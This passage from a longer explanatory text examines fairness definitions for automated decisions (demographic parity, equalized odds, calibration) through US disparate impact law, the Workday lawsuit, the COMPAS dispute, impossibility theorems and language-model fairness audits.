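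The obvious remedy is to rank people within each group and select from the top, as the group-specific thresholds do. This raises the number of qualified people from group B who get an interview from 210 to 232. But a ranking needs a score, and a score needs labels, while the case for parity is based on doubts about those labels. Ranking within groups does require a milder assumption, because labels that understate everyone in group B to the same degree still put them in the right order.

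Equal selection rates can have mixed effects later on, even when the selections are well chosen. They might narrow the difference in base rates, because jobs build experience and loans build credit histories. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied this possibility in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* with a model of lending in which repayment raises a borrower's credit score and default lowers it. They found that requiring demographic parity could raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged, or lower it if lenders had to approve too many people who were likely to default.

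### From Griggs to the 1991 statute

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The most familiar violation is *disparate treatment*, intentionally treating someone differently because of one of these characteristics. Disparate impact law concerns neutral rules with unequal effects. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds. This requirement excludes more women than men and is unlawful unless the employer can justify it by business necessity.

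Disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing mark on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had been concerned with the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion written to narrow the doctrine, points out that the finding about intent was controversial. Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect.

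In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a racial, ethnic or sex group counts as discrimination unless the employer has *validated* it. An employer can validate a test by showing that its scores correlate with job performance, that it covers important parts of the work, or that it measures a trait the job requires.

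Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer in the example has a ratio of 0.56, so it could expect scrutiny.

The Supreme Court made these lawsuits harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery used statistics showing that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white workers and the better jobs mostly to white workers. The Court required them to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. It reasoned that employers who had to justify every imbalance might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. It also left the burden of persuasion on the workers even after the employer offered a business justification. Congress reversed the ruling on the burden of persuasion in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact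 doctrine into Title VII.

A case that gets as far as trial now has three steps, which apply to the example as follows:

1. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Here they would point to the score and its threshold of 0.5, and to selection rates of 50% and 28%.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) gives the example of showing that it predicts who will do the job well. A calibrated score would be good evidence of this, provided that "qualified" reflects what the job requires.
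3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity, such as an equally accurate model that selects more people from group B.

### Why a ratio of 0.8 doesn't decide a case

An employer can have a ratio above 0.8 and still lose a disparate impact case. Suppose a large company receives 10,000 applications from each of two groups and selects 50% of one and 42% of the other. The ratio is 0.84, but with so many applications, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance. Even when the ratio is above 0.8, the Guidelines treat a difference as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

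A system that satisfied demographic parity could still create liability at an intermediate step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam as the first stage of promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted about 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white candidates, so the final outcome favoured the Black candidates as a group. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence against claims by candidates who had failed the exam, because Title VII protects individuals.

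A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 doesn't establish liability. If an employer selects four of ten people from one group and two of ten from another, the ratio is 0.5, but one different decision in each group would make the rates equal. Even a large and reliable disparity establishes only the first step of the applicants' case. The employer still wins if it can justify the practice and the applicants can't identify a suitable alternative. Title VII also states that it doesn't require employers to give any group preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance.

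Demographic parity treats unequal selection rates as unfair in themselves, while disparate impact law uses them to decide when an employer has to justify its selection process. Computer scientists have often blurred this difference. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less between two groups' selection rates. This definition makes it possible to prove theorems about disparate impact, but it leaves out the employer's defence.

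### Two direct routes to parity

Group-specific thresholds equalise selection rates by changing the decision rule, not the model. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues proved that the best decision rule under demographic parity ranks people by their estimated probability of the outcome and applies a separate threshold to each group.

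Feldman and colleagues changed the data instead. They first connected the ratio to how well someone could guess a person's group. Write s_A and s_B for the selection rates, with s_A the higher, and guess that everyone selected belongs to group A and everyone rejected to group B. This is wrong for a share 1 − s_A of group A and a share s_B of group B, so the average of the two error rates is (1 − s_A + s_B)/2. If the ratio is 0.8 or less, then s_A is at least 1.25 × s_B, and

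average error ≤ 1/2 − s_B/8

The decisions of any system that fails the 0.8 test therefore reveal group membership better than chance. If no predictor can guess the group from the data with an average error this low, then no decision rule that uses only those data can fail the test. The bound is 46.5% at s_B = 28% and rises to 49.75% at s_B = 2%, so at low selection rates the data must be almost useless for guessing the group before the bound guarantees a ratio above 0.8.

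Their repair makes each numerical feature less informative about the group while keeping the order of people within each group. Suppose the 90th percentile on a test is 84 in group A and 76 in group B. An applicant at the 90th percentile of either group might receive a repaired score of 80. The repair does the same at every other percentile, so the two groups end up with identical distributions on that feature. A partial repair moves each score part of the way, which preserves more of the original information but also more of the gap. The method repairs one feature at a time, so if two features rise together in group A and are unrelated in group B, a model can still use the combination to tell the groups apart.

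Both methods require the employer to know each applicant's group when making the decision, and both can lead to different decisions for two people with identical files because they belong to different groups. That is hard to distinguish from disparate treatment. In 1991, Congress also prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers could dispute whether a machine-generated résumé score is such a test, but an employer who used either method in the United States would be taking a serious legal risk.

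*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how avoiding disparate impact can lead to disparate treatment. White candidates did better than others on promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and of Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that an employer cannot take such a race-based step without a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A ratio well below 0.8 was not enough, because the city had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had rejected an equally valid alternative. Feldman and colleagues later used data from these exams in one of their tests.

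The Court left more room for decisions made in advance, saying that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This distinction favours erasure over group-specific thresholds because, once fitted, an eraser such as LEACE doesn't use the applicant's group. It also favours choosing the less unequal of two equally accurate models before anyone applies. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts adopted that view for private employers, erasure intended to equalise selection rates could be open to legal challenge too.

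### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). Its stated goal was to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* notes in a critique. The order directed agencies to make enforcement a low priority. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, it also directed the Attorney General to identify state laws that impose this liability and determine whether federal law overrides them.

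In September 2025 the EEOC announced that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2026) objected that this left workers to prove discrimination on their own when a pattern was clear but individual cases were hard to prove. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, and several other departments did the same.

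The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded in its opinion of 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII was unconstitutional because it made employers liable for unequal effects without regard to their likely intent. The Office reasoned that an employer can't avoid the risk by being neutral, because nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another. Validation is expensive, and the Guidelines list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study. An employer may therefore find it easier to watch its racial numbers and adjust them, which is the discrimination that Title VII prohibits. *Ricci* is the Office's main example, and the Supreme Court had expressed the same worry about quotas in *Wards Cove*.

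The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that read the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that some alternative would work equally well and cost no more. Employers would need to show only that the practice was a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and many practices would start with a presumption in their favour. The Office's list of these practices includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, similar to those the Court rejected in *Griggs*.

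A group of former EEOC leaders and other practitioners, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argued that Title VII was never limited to intentional discrimination, because its text has since 1964 covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They criticised the Office for relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, when the majority had already reconciled the two doctrines. They said that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts and was no guide to employment. They also complained that the Office offered no evidence that the established interpretation pushes employers into race-based decisions.

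The Office's account of employers' incentives is plausible, and *Ricci* shows that at least one public employer responded to them. But one case doesn't establish how common that response is. The statute's second step also requires the employer to show job-relatedness, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in the employer's favour.

For AI hiring tools, the choice between these interpretations matters most when nobody has tested whether a score predicts job performance. A validated score should pass under either. An untested score that ranks applicants by their resemblance to past hires has some plausible connection to the job, so it might satisfy the Office's standard, but it would probably fail the stricter one. The former officials called disparate impact law one of the few legal guardrails that make employers check such systems for unjustified barriers.

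### The law on 6 December 2026

The opinion binds federal agencies, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains. But Husch Blackwell stresses that it does not amend Title VII or bind the courts. The 1991 provisions remain in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue under them.

Agencies have acted on it quickly. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued an interim rule, effective 31 July, that removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations but still requires federal agencies to use job-related and professionally developed selection procedures. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited. The EEOC's vote to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records became public on 8 October, when Colvin's *EEOC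 votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reported it.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, though the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warned that such dates often slip. The agency has since sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. As of 6 December there was no sign of a final rule, so the Guidelines and their four-fifths rule still appeared to be in place at the EEOC.

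Rescission would remove the standard method for proving that a test is job-related, but employers would still have to prove it. Courts may continue to use the Guidelines' principles because they draw on Supreme Court decisions and decades of research on testing. Some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government, with their own disparate impact standards and mandatory audits of automated hiring tools. A national employer may have to follow the strictest of these rules.

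### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of these rules for AI is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, filed it in 2023. He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*).

Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco held that the company could still be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim.

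On 22 June 2026, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, Lin ruled again. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law even for applicants who live and seek jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history, but dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

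Workday denies the allegations. It says its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups. The testing could help its defence. The statement about qualifications is less persuasive against a disparate impact claim, because an employment gap can look like a fact about qualifications and still reveal a disability.

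No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Several claims in the case also fall outside the Justice Department's opinion, which interprets only Title VII. The California claims rest on state law, and the disability and age claims rest on two other federal statutes. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address the age statute's disparate impact rules.

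## Equal error rates or calibrated scores, and why the definitions conflict

Equalized odds and predictive parity both depend on the true outcome Y, unlike demographic parity, but a system can satisfy one and violate the other on the same data. A 2016 dispute about a score that American courts use showed this conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 by their risk of committing another crime. Courts consult such ratings when deciding bail, parole and sometimes sentences. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, gave people before trial in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports the results, counting any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

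The positive outcome is the bad one here. Y = 1 means that the person reoffended, and Ŷ = 1 means a higher-risk rating. A false positive therefore harms the defendant, while in hiring a false negative denies a qualified applicant an interview.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: reoffended, out of all defendants | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Rated higher risk, out of all defendants | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
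| False-positive rate: rated higher risk, out of those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False-negative rate: rated low risk, out of those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, out of those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among people who reoffended, white defendants were much more likely to have a low-risk rating.

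Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, considered how far a judge can rely on a higher-risk rating. The rating was correct for 63% of the Black defendants who received it and 59% of the white defendants. This share is the rating's *precision*, and predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups. The two figures are close, and in its *Response to ProPublica* Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also calibrated. ProPublica answered that the results look very different from the perspective of defendants, especially those wrongly classified as future criminals.

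Both sides calculated correctly, but they disagreed about whether to compare people who had the same outcome or people who received the same rating.

### The case for equal error rates

A defendant who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a higher-risk rating, so it seems unfair if the chance of getting one depends on race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers a simple policy in which a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to the penalty. Non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false-positive rate then receive a larger average penalty than those in the other group, and the difference is that fixed amount multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. The gap in Broward County was 21 percentage points, so if a higher-risk rating added ten months in custody, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months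 more, on average, than white defendants who would not have.

The fullest defence of equal error rates comes from the 2016 paper in which Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds. Their main argument is that the burden of uncertain predictions should fall on the decision maker, who can improve them. Suppose a lender's data predict repayment poorly for a small group. A lender that maximises profit may turn most of the group away, including creditworthy members. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of creditworthy borrowers in every group. The lender then loses more money to defaults, but it can reduce those losses by collecting better data, which rejected borrowers cannot do.

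Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under different fairness definitions, assuming it profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. With one threshold for everybody, the lender made 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity yielded 92.8% of the maximum, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit more than equal opportunity because it also limits how well the lender can screen out defaulters, so the lender has to classify every group as badly as the group for which the score works worst.

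Their method also relies on group-specific thresholds. Equal opportunity needs only one threshold for each group, but equalized odds usually needs lotteries as well. In the hiring example, the employer could proceed as follows:

- In group A, interview everyone who scored 0.9 and draw lots for 210 of the 250 who scored 0.7.
- In group B, interview everyone who scored 0.9 or 0.7 and draw lots for 67 of the 180 who scored 0.2.

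The true-positive rate is then about 74% in both groups and the false-positive rate about 18%, but the selection rates are 46% and 35%. This method carries the same legal risk as the thresholds that equalise selection rates.

### The case for calibrated scores

That procedure rejects 40 people from group A who each have a 70% chance of being qualified, and interviews 67 from group B who each have a 20% chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object to this in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, arguing that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. A single threshold on an accurate score does that, but usually produces unequal error rates.

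The reason is a statistical effect known as *infra-marginality*. Error rates depend on how risk is distributed across everyone, including people far from the threshold whose treatment nobody disputes. Suppose another 300 people from group B apply, all with a score of 0.1. The employer rejects them, although 30 are qualified. The false-positive rate in group B falls from 10% to about 7% and the true-positive rate from 70% to about 64%, even though the employer treats every earlier applicant as before. Because error rates can change this much depending on who else applies, it is hard to treat a gap in them as proof that the employer wronged anyone.

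Calibration also matters in practice. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of the outcome in one group and a 50% chance in another, a decision-maker who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. COMPAS scores were miscalibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so a judge who took the rating at face value would have been too harsh on women. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women for this reason. This remedy makes predictions fairer by using the protected attribute instead of erasing it.

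But calibration is easy to satisfy with a bad score. The employer could give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3. These scores equal the groups' base rates, so they are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.4 selects all of group A and nobody from group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about redlining. A bank that ignores income and credit history and judges applicants only by neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

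Calibration is therefore only part of Corbett-Davies and Goel's case, which also depends on using the relevant information about each person. An auditor who sees only the scores and outcomes may be unable to tell whether a company has used that information.

### Three conflicts

Each definition has merit, but we can show with simple algebra that they cannot all hold when base rates differ. Let p be a group's base rate, and let TPR and FPR be its true-positive and false-positive rates.

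**Demographic parity and equalized odds.** The people selected are the qualified people who pass and the unqualified people who pass:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives:

gap in selection rates = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

The gap in selection rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, in which case the decision has nothing to do with who is qualified. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, the employer selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76. For a perfect classifier, TPR − FPR is 1, so the gap equals the difference in base rates and the ratio is 0.6. Among systems that satisfy equalized odds, the better a system distinguishes qualified from unqualified people, the wider the gap.

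**Demographic parity and sufficiency.** Let s be the selection rate, v the share of qualified people among those selected, and w the share among those rejected. Every qualified person is in one set or the other, so:

p = s × v + (1 − s) × w

Sufficiency makes v and w equal across groups, and demographic parity makes s equal. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The average of a calibrated score within a group is the group's base rate, so two groups with the same distribution of calibrated scores also have the same base rate.

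Predictive parity alone is not enough for this proof, which requires full sufficiency. If the employer interviewed 70 people from each group, all with a score of 0.9, the selection rate would be 7% and precision would be 90% in both groups. Sufficiency would still fail, because 47% of the people rejected from group A would be qualified, compared with 25% from group B. A calibrated score can also give equal selection rates if each group has a different threshold, but the resulting decisions won't satisfy sufficiency.

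**Equalized odds and predictive parity.** In a group of n people, the system correctly selects n × p × TPR. If these make up a share v of everyone selected, the number wrongly selected is (1 − v)/v times as large. Dividing that number by the n × (1 − p) people who are unqualified gives the false-positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × TPR

Chouldechova published this identity in her analysis of COMPAS. If two groups have the same precision and the same TPR, their false-positive rates (FPRs) must differ whenever their base rates do, apart from degenerate cases. For example, if TPR and precision are both 80% in each group, the FPR must be 20% in group A and 8.6% in group B. If the employer instead sets the TPR to 80% and the FPR to 20% in both groups, precision is 80% in group A and 63% in group B.

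In one degenerate case, the system never selects an unqualified person. Precision is then 100% and the FPR is zero in every group, so equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold even if the system misses half of the qualified people in each group. Sufficiency would still fail with unequal base rates, because the share of rejected people who are qualified would differ between groups. When base rates differ, a useful system can satisfy both equalized odds and full sufficiency only if it is perfect.

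| System | Selection rates, A and B | Ratio | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery for half of the applicants | 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 30% |
| Equal error rates | 50%, 38% | 0.76 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 63% |
| Equal precision and equal TPR | 50%, 30% | 0.60 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 8.6% | 80%, 80% |
| Perfect classifier | 50%, 30% | 0.60 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

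Perfect prediction satisfies both equalized odds and sufficiency, but it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ between groups. A company that wants equal selection rates therefore can't rely on better models to produce them.

The difference in base rates accounts for much of the COMPAS disparity in false-positive rates, but not all of it. The ratio p/(1 − p) in Chouldechova's identity was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so even with equal precision and true-positive rates, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual figure was 1.9 times. Northpointe could have equalised false-positive rates at the same level of precision by accepting a larger gap in true-positive rates, because the identity does not determine which rate has to differ.

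A mistake in ProPublica's data hurt the evidence based on precision more than the evidence based on error rates. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, because the first is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the second only among reoffenders. Precision combines the two groups, so it depends on their proportions. With ProPublica's overall error rates and the corrected base rate, precision for all defendants would be about 52% instead of 61%.

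### The theorem about scores

The proof of the third conflict needs a threshold, so one might hope to escape by giving judges the score itself. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed off this route. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People with a positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
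- People with a negative outcome have the same average score in each group.

The second and third conditions extend equal error rates to scores. By the theorem, all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. This limit applies to any method of producing scores, including probability estimates by a panel of human experts.

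Let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y the average score of people with a positive outcome. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

For group A, where p is 0.5, this simplifies to y = 1 − x. For group B, where p is 0.3, it becomes y = 1 − (7/3)x. If the second and third conditions hold, the same pair (x, y) has to lie on both lines. The lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two lines would coincide and many pairs would work.

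The employer's score is calibrated, so it has to fail at least one of the other conditions, and it fails both. Qualified applicants score 0.69 on average in group A and 0.57 in group B, while unqualified applicants average 0.31 in group A and 0.18 in group B.

Similar conflicts arise when a decision is more complicated than yes or no. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) considers how much different groups benefit from a scarce public resource, and proves that fairness measures that seem to share the same goal can be incompatible.

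### How close a system can come

Real hiring systems don't need exactly equal error rates, so the exact theorems may matter less in practice than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score nearly satisfies all three conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But "nearly" can include a wide range of deviations, and they didn't explore how wide.

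Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, did. They first asked when two groups could have similar false-positive rates, false-negative rates and overall accuracy. If γ is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the difference in base rates, the share of all combinations of error rates that leave room for a solution is:

4γ/δ − 4γ²/δ²

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and base rates of 50% and 30%, this comes to 75%. But equal accuracy is a fairly weak requirement. They couldn't find an equally simple formula for precision, so they counted solutions by computer. With a tolerance of zero, solutions existed only when base rates were equal, but with a tolerance of 5 points there were many as long as base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

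They then tested five real datasets, covering exam results, loan defaults, diabetes and several outcomes from the US census. In 29 of 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected attribute, they could choose how many people to select so that error rates and precision were all approximately equal across groups. The size of the difference in base rates only partly predicted whether they would succeed. They succeeded for long commutes, where base rates for racial groups ranged from 49% to 69%, but failed for a German exam where the rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. Solutions were generally easier to find when base rates were close to 50%. They were harder to find for combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, because smaller groups tend to differ more.

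These results are encouraging, but weaker than the number 29 makes them seem. Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to search for a suitable set of people, and no employer has those outcomes when it decides whom to interview. They showed that a fair set existed but did not show how to train a model to find it.

In the hiring example, the employer could interview all 70 people in group B who scored 0.9 and choose 117 by lot from the 250 in group A with the same score. Both groups would then have a precision of 90% and a TPR of 21%, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 1%. This comes very close to satisfying both equalized odds and predictive parity, partly because false-positive rates are low when a system selects few people. Bell and colleagues also found that solutions are easier to find when places are scarce. But the employer would interview only 187 people and miss 79% of the qualified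 ones. If it still wanted 780 interviews, no rule based on this score could keep all three gaps within 5 points.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives the best available trade-off between approximate fairness and predictive signal. The more the base rates differ between groups, the more fairness a developer has to give up to keep the same signal. A developer can probably ignore the conflict if the base rates are 50% and 45%, but probably not if they are 50% and 10%.

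### Whether fairness requires any of these definitions

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most of these definitions are not requirements of fairness, so their incompatibility is much less troubling than it looks. If fairness required satisfying all of them, fair prediction would usually be impossible.

Hedden imagined people in two rooms, each person holding a coin with a known chance of landing heads. The task is to predict how each coin will land, and the obvious rule is to predict heads whenever the chance is above one half. This rule uses the only relevant fact about each person and does not depend on which room they are in, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anybody.

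Suppose each of the 2,000 applicants holds one of the coins, and its chance of heads equals the applicant's score. The rule then gives the same results as the employer's original threshold of 0.5, so it fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the scores are calibrated. Hedden concluded that, of the criteria he examined, only calibration within groups might be necessary for fairness.

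The argument is strong against the view that unequal error rates are unfair by definition. They can still be evidence of unfairness, just as an unusual number of deaths in a hospital ward is evidence of bad care but not proof. The argument's relevance to COMPAS depends on how closely people resemble the coins. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues argued in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that people differ from coins in a way that matters morally. The prediction about a coin depends on that coin alone, whereas a person's risk score depends on what similar people did in the past.

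Reoffending also differs from a coin toss because the outcome often goes unobserved. COMPAS predicts crime, but ProPublica and Northpointe could count only arrests. Suppose that 40% of each group reoffends and that police arrest 90% of reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The recorded base rates are then 36% and 24%. A score calibrated to arrests will overstate the first group's risk relative to the second's, and an auditor who uses the same records will not detect the error. If the auditor could observe the crimes themselves, the base rates in this example would be equal and the impossibility theorems would not apply.

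Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrest records can be biased, noting that Black and white people who commit the same minor drug offence are often arrested at different rates. Developers therefore often predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias. ProPublica also examined the violent-crime score and found that Black defendants were still about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated higher risk. This suggests that biased records of minor crime don't explain the whole disparity, but it can't show whether the score was unfair, because differences in base rates could produce the same pattern.

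Biased labels make error rates unreliable too. Hardt and colleagues therefore advised developers to choose reliable outcomes and presented equalized odds as a way to find problems that need investigation, not as proof of fairness.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that some problems cannot be detected by any definition that uses only the outcome, the score and the protected attribute. They described two lenders. One adjusts an applicant's score according to something like the language spoken at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. The other uses income, which affects repayment directly and happens to differ between groups. Most people would find the first lender's method more objectionable, but the two cases were constructed so that the outcomes, scores and groups had exactly the same statistics, so no such definition can distinguish them.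 *The Pokémon Theorem* extends this doubt to longer lists of criteria, and proves that no finite checklist can certify a model as fair.

People still need a moral reason to choose one definition over another. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) treats demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity as versions of equality of opportunity, the principle that equally deserving people should have equal prospects. The versions differ in what makes people equally deserving. Under demographic parity, everyone has the same claim to the benefit, while under equalized odds the claim depends on the true outcome, which makes sense only if that outcome is recorded reliably.

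### Language models

Researchers who test language models face the same disagreements, as well as new difficulties in applying the definitions. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which "unknown" is sometimes the right answer. Many of the usual metrics are hard to interpret with three possible answers, and practitioners have no agreed procedure for choosing among the rest. The paper also cites a survey that found researchers often choose bias metrics for convenience.

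Demographic parity tends to be the convenient choice because it needs no record of the true outcome. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) develops a method for outsiders to audit a language model using only its answers. The paper studies only demographic parity, though the method would extend to other metrics that compare conditional probabilities.

*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tests models on real criminal cases and compares each sentence they give with the one the judge imposed. It separately measures whether a model gives different sentences when asked the same question twice, whether its sentences vary with personal characteristics, and whether its errors are larger for some groups than others. The last measure is similar to equal error rates, and it has the same weakness as the arrest data. If judges were harsher on one group, a model that copied them would appear equally accurate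 for everyone. The second measure is useful because it doesn't treat the judges' sentences as correct.

The same algebra applies when several models decide together, because their joint decisions still have one selection rate and one pair of error rates for each group. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two language-model agents negotiated over three rounds about which hospital patients should receive scarce care. The final allocation could satisfy fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone. Negotiation may well be a good way to find a reasonable compromise, but Chaki and colleagues say that it "navigates rather than resolves" the underlying constraint.

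## Whether erasure equalises selection rates

Among the fairness definitions that conflict when base rates differ, demographic parity is the most likely to be satisfied by erasure, because neither erasure nor demographic parity involves the true outcome. If an edited representation is fully independent of the protected attribute, every decision rule that uses only that representation selects both groups at the same rate. But practical erasers don't achieve full independence, and the most popular ones aren't designed to. The remaining gap in selection rates depends on what the eraser equalised and how the classifier uses the edited representation.

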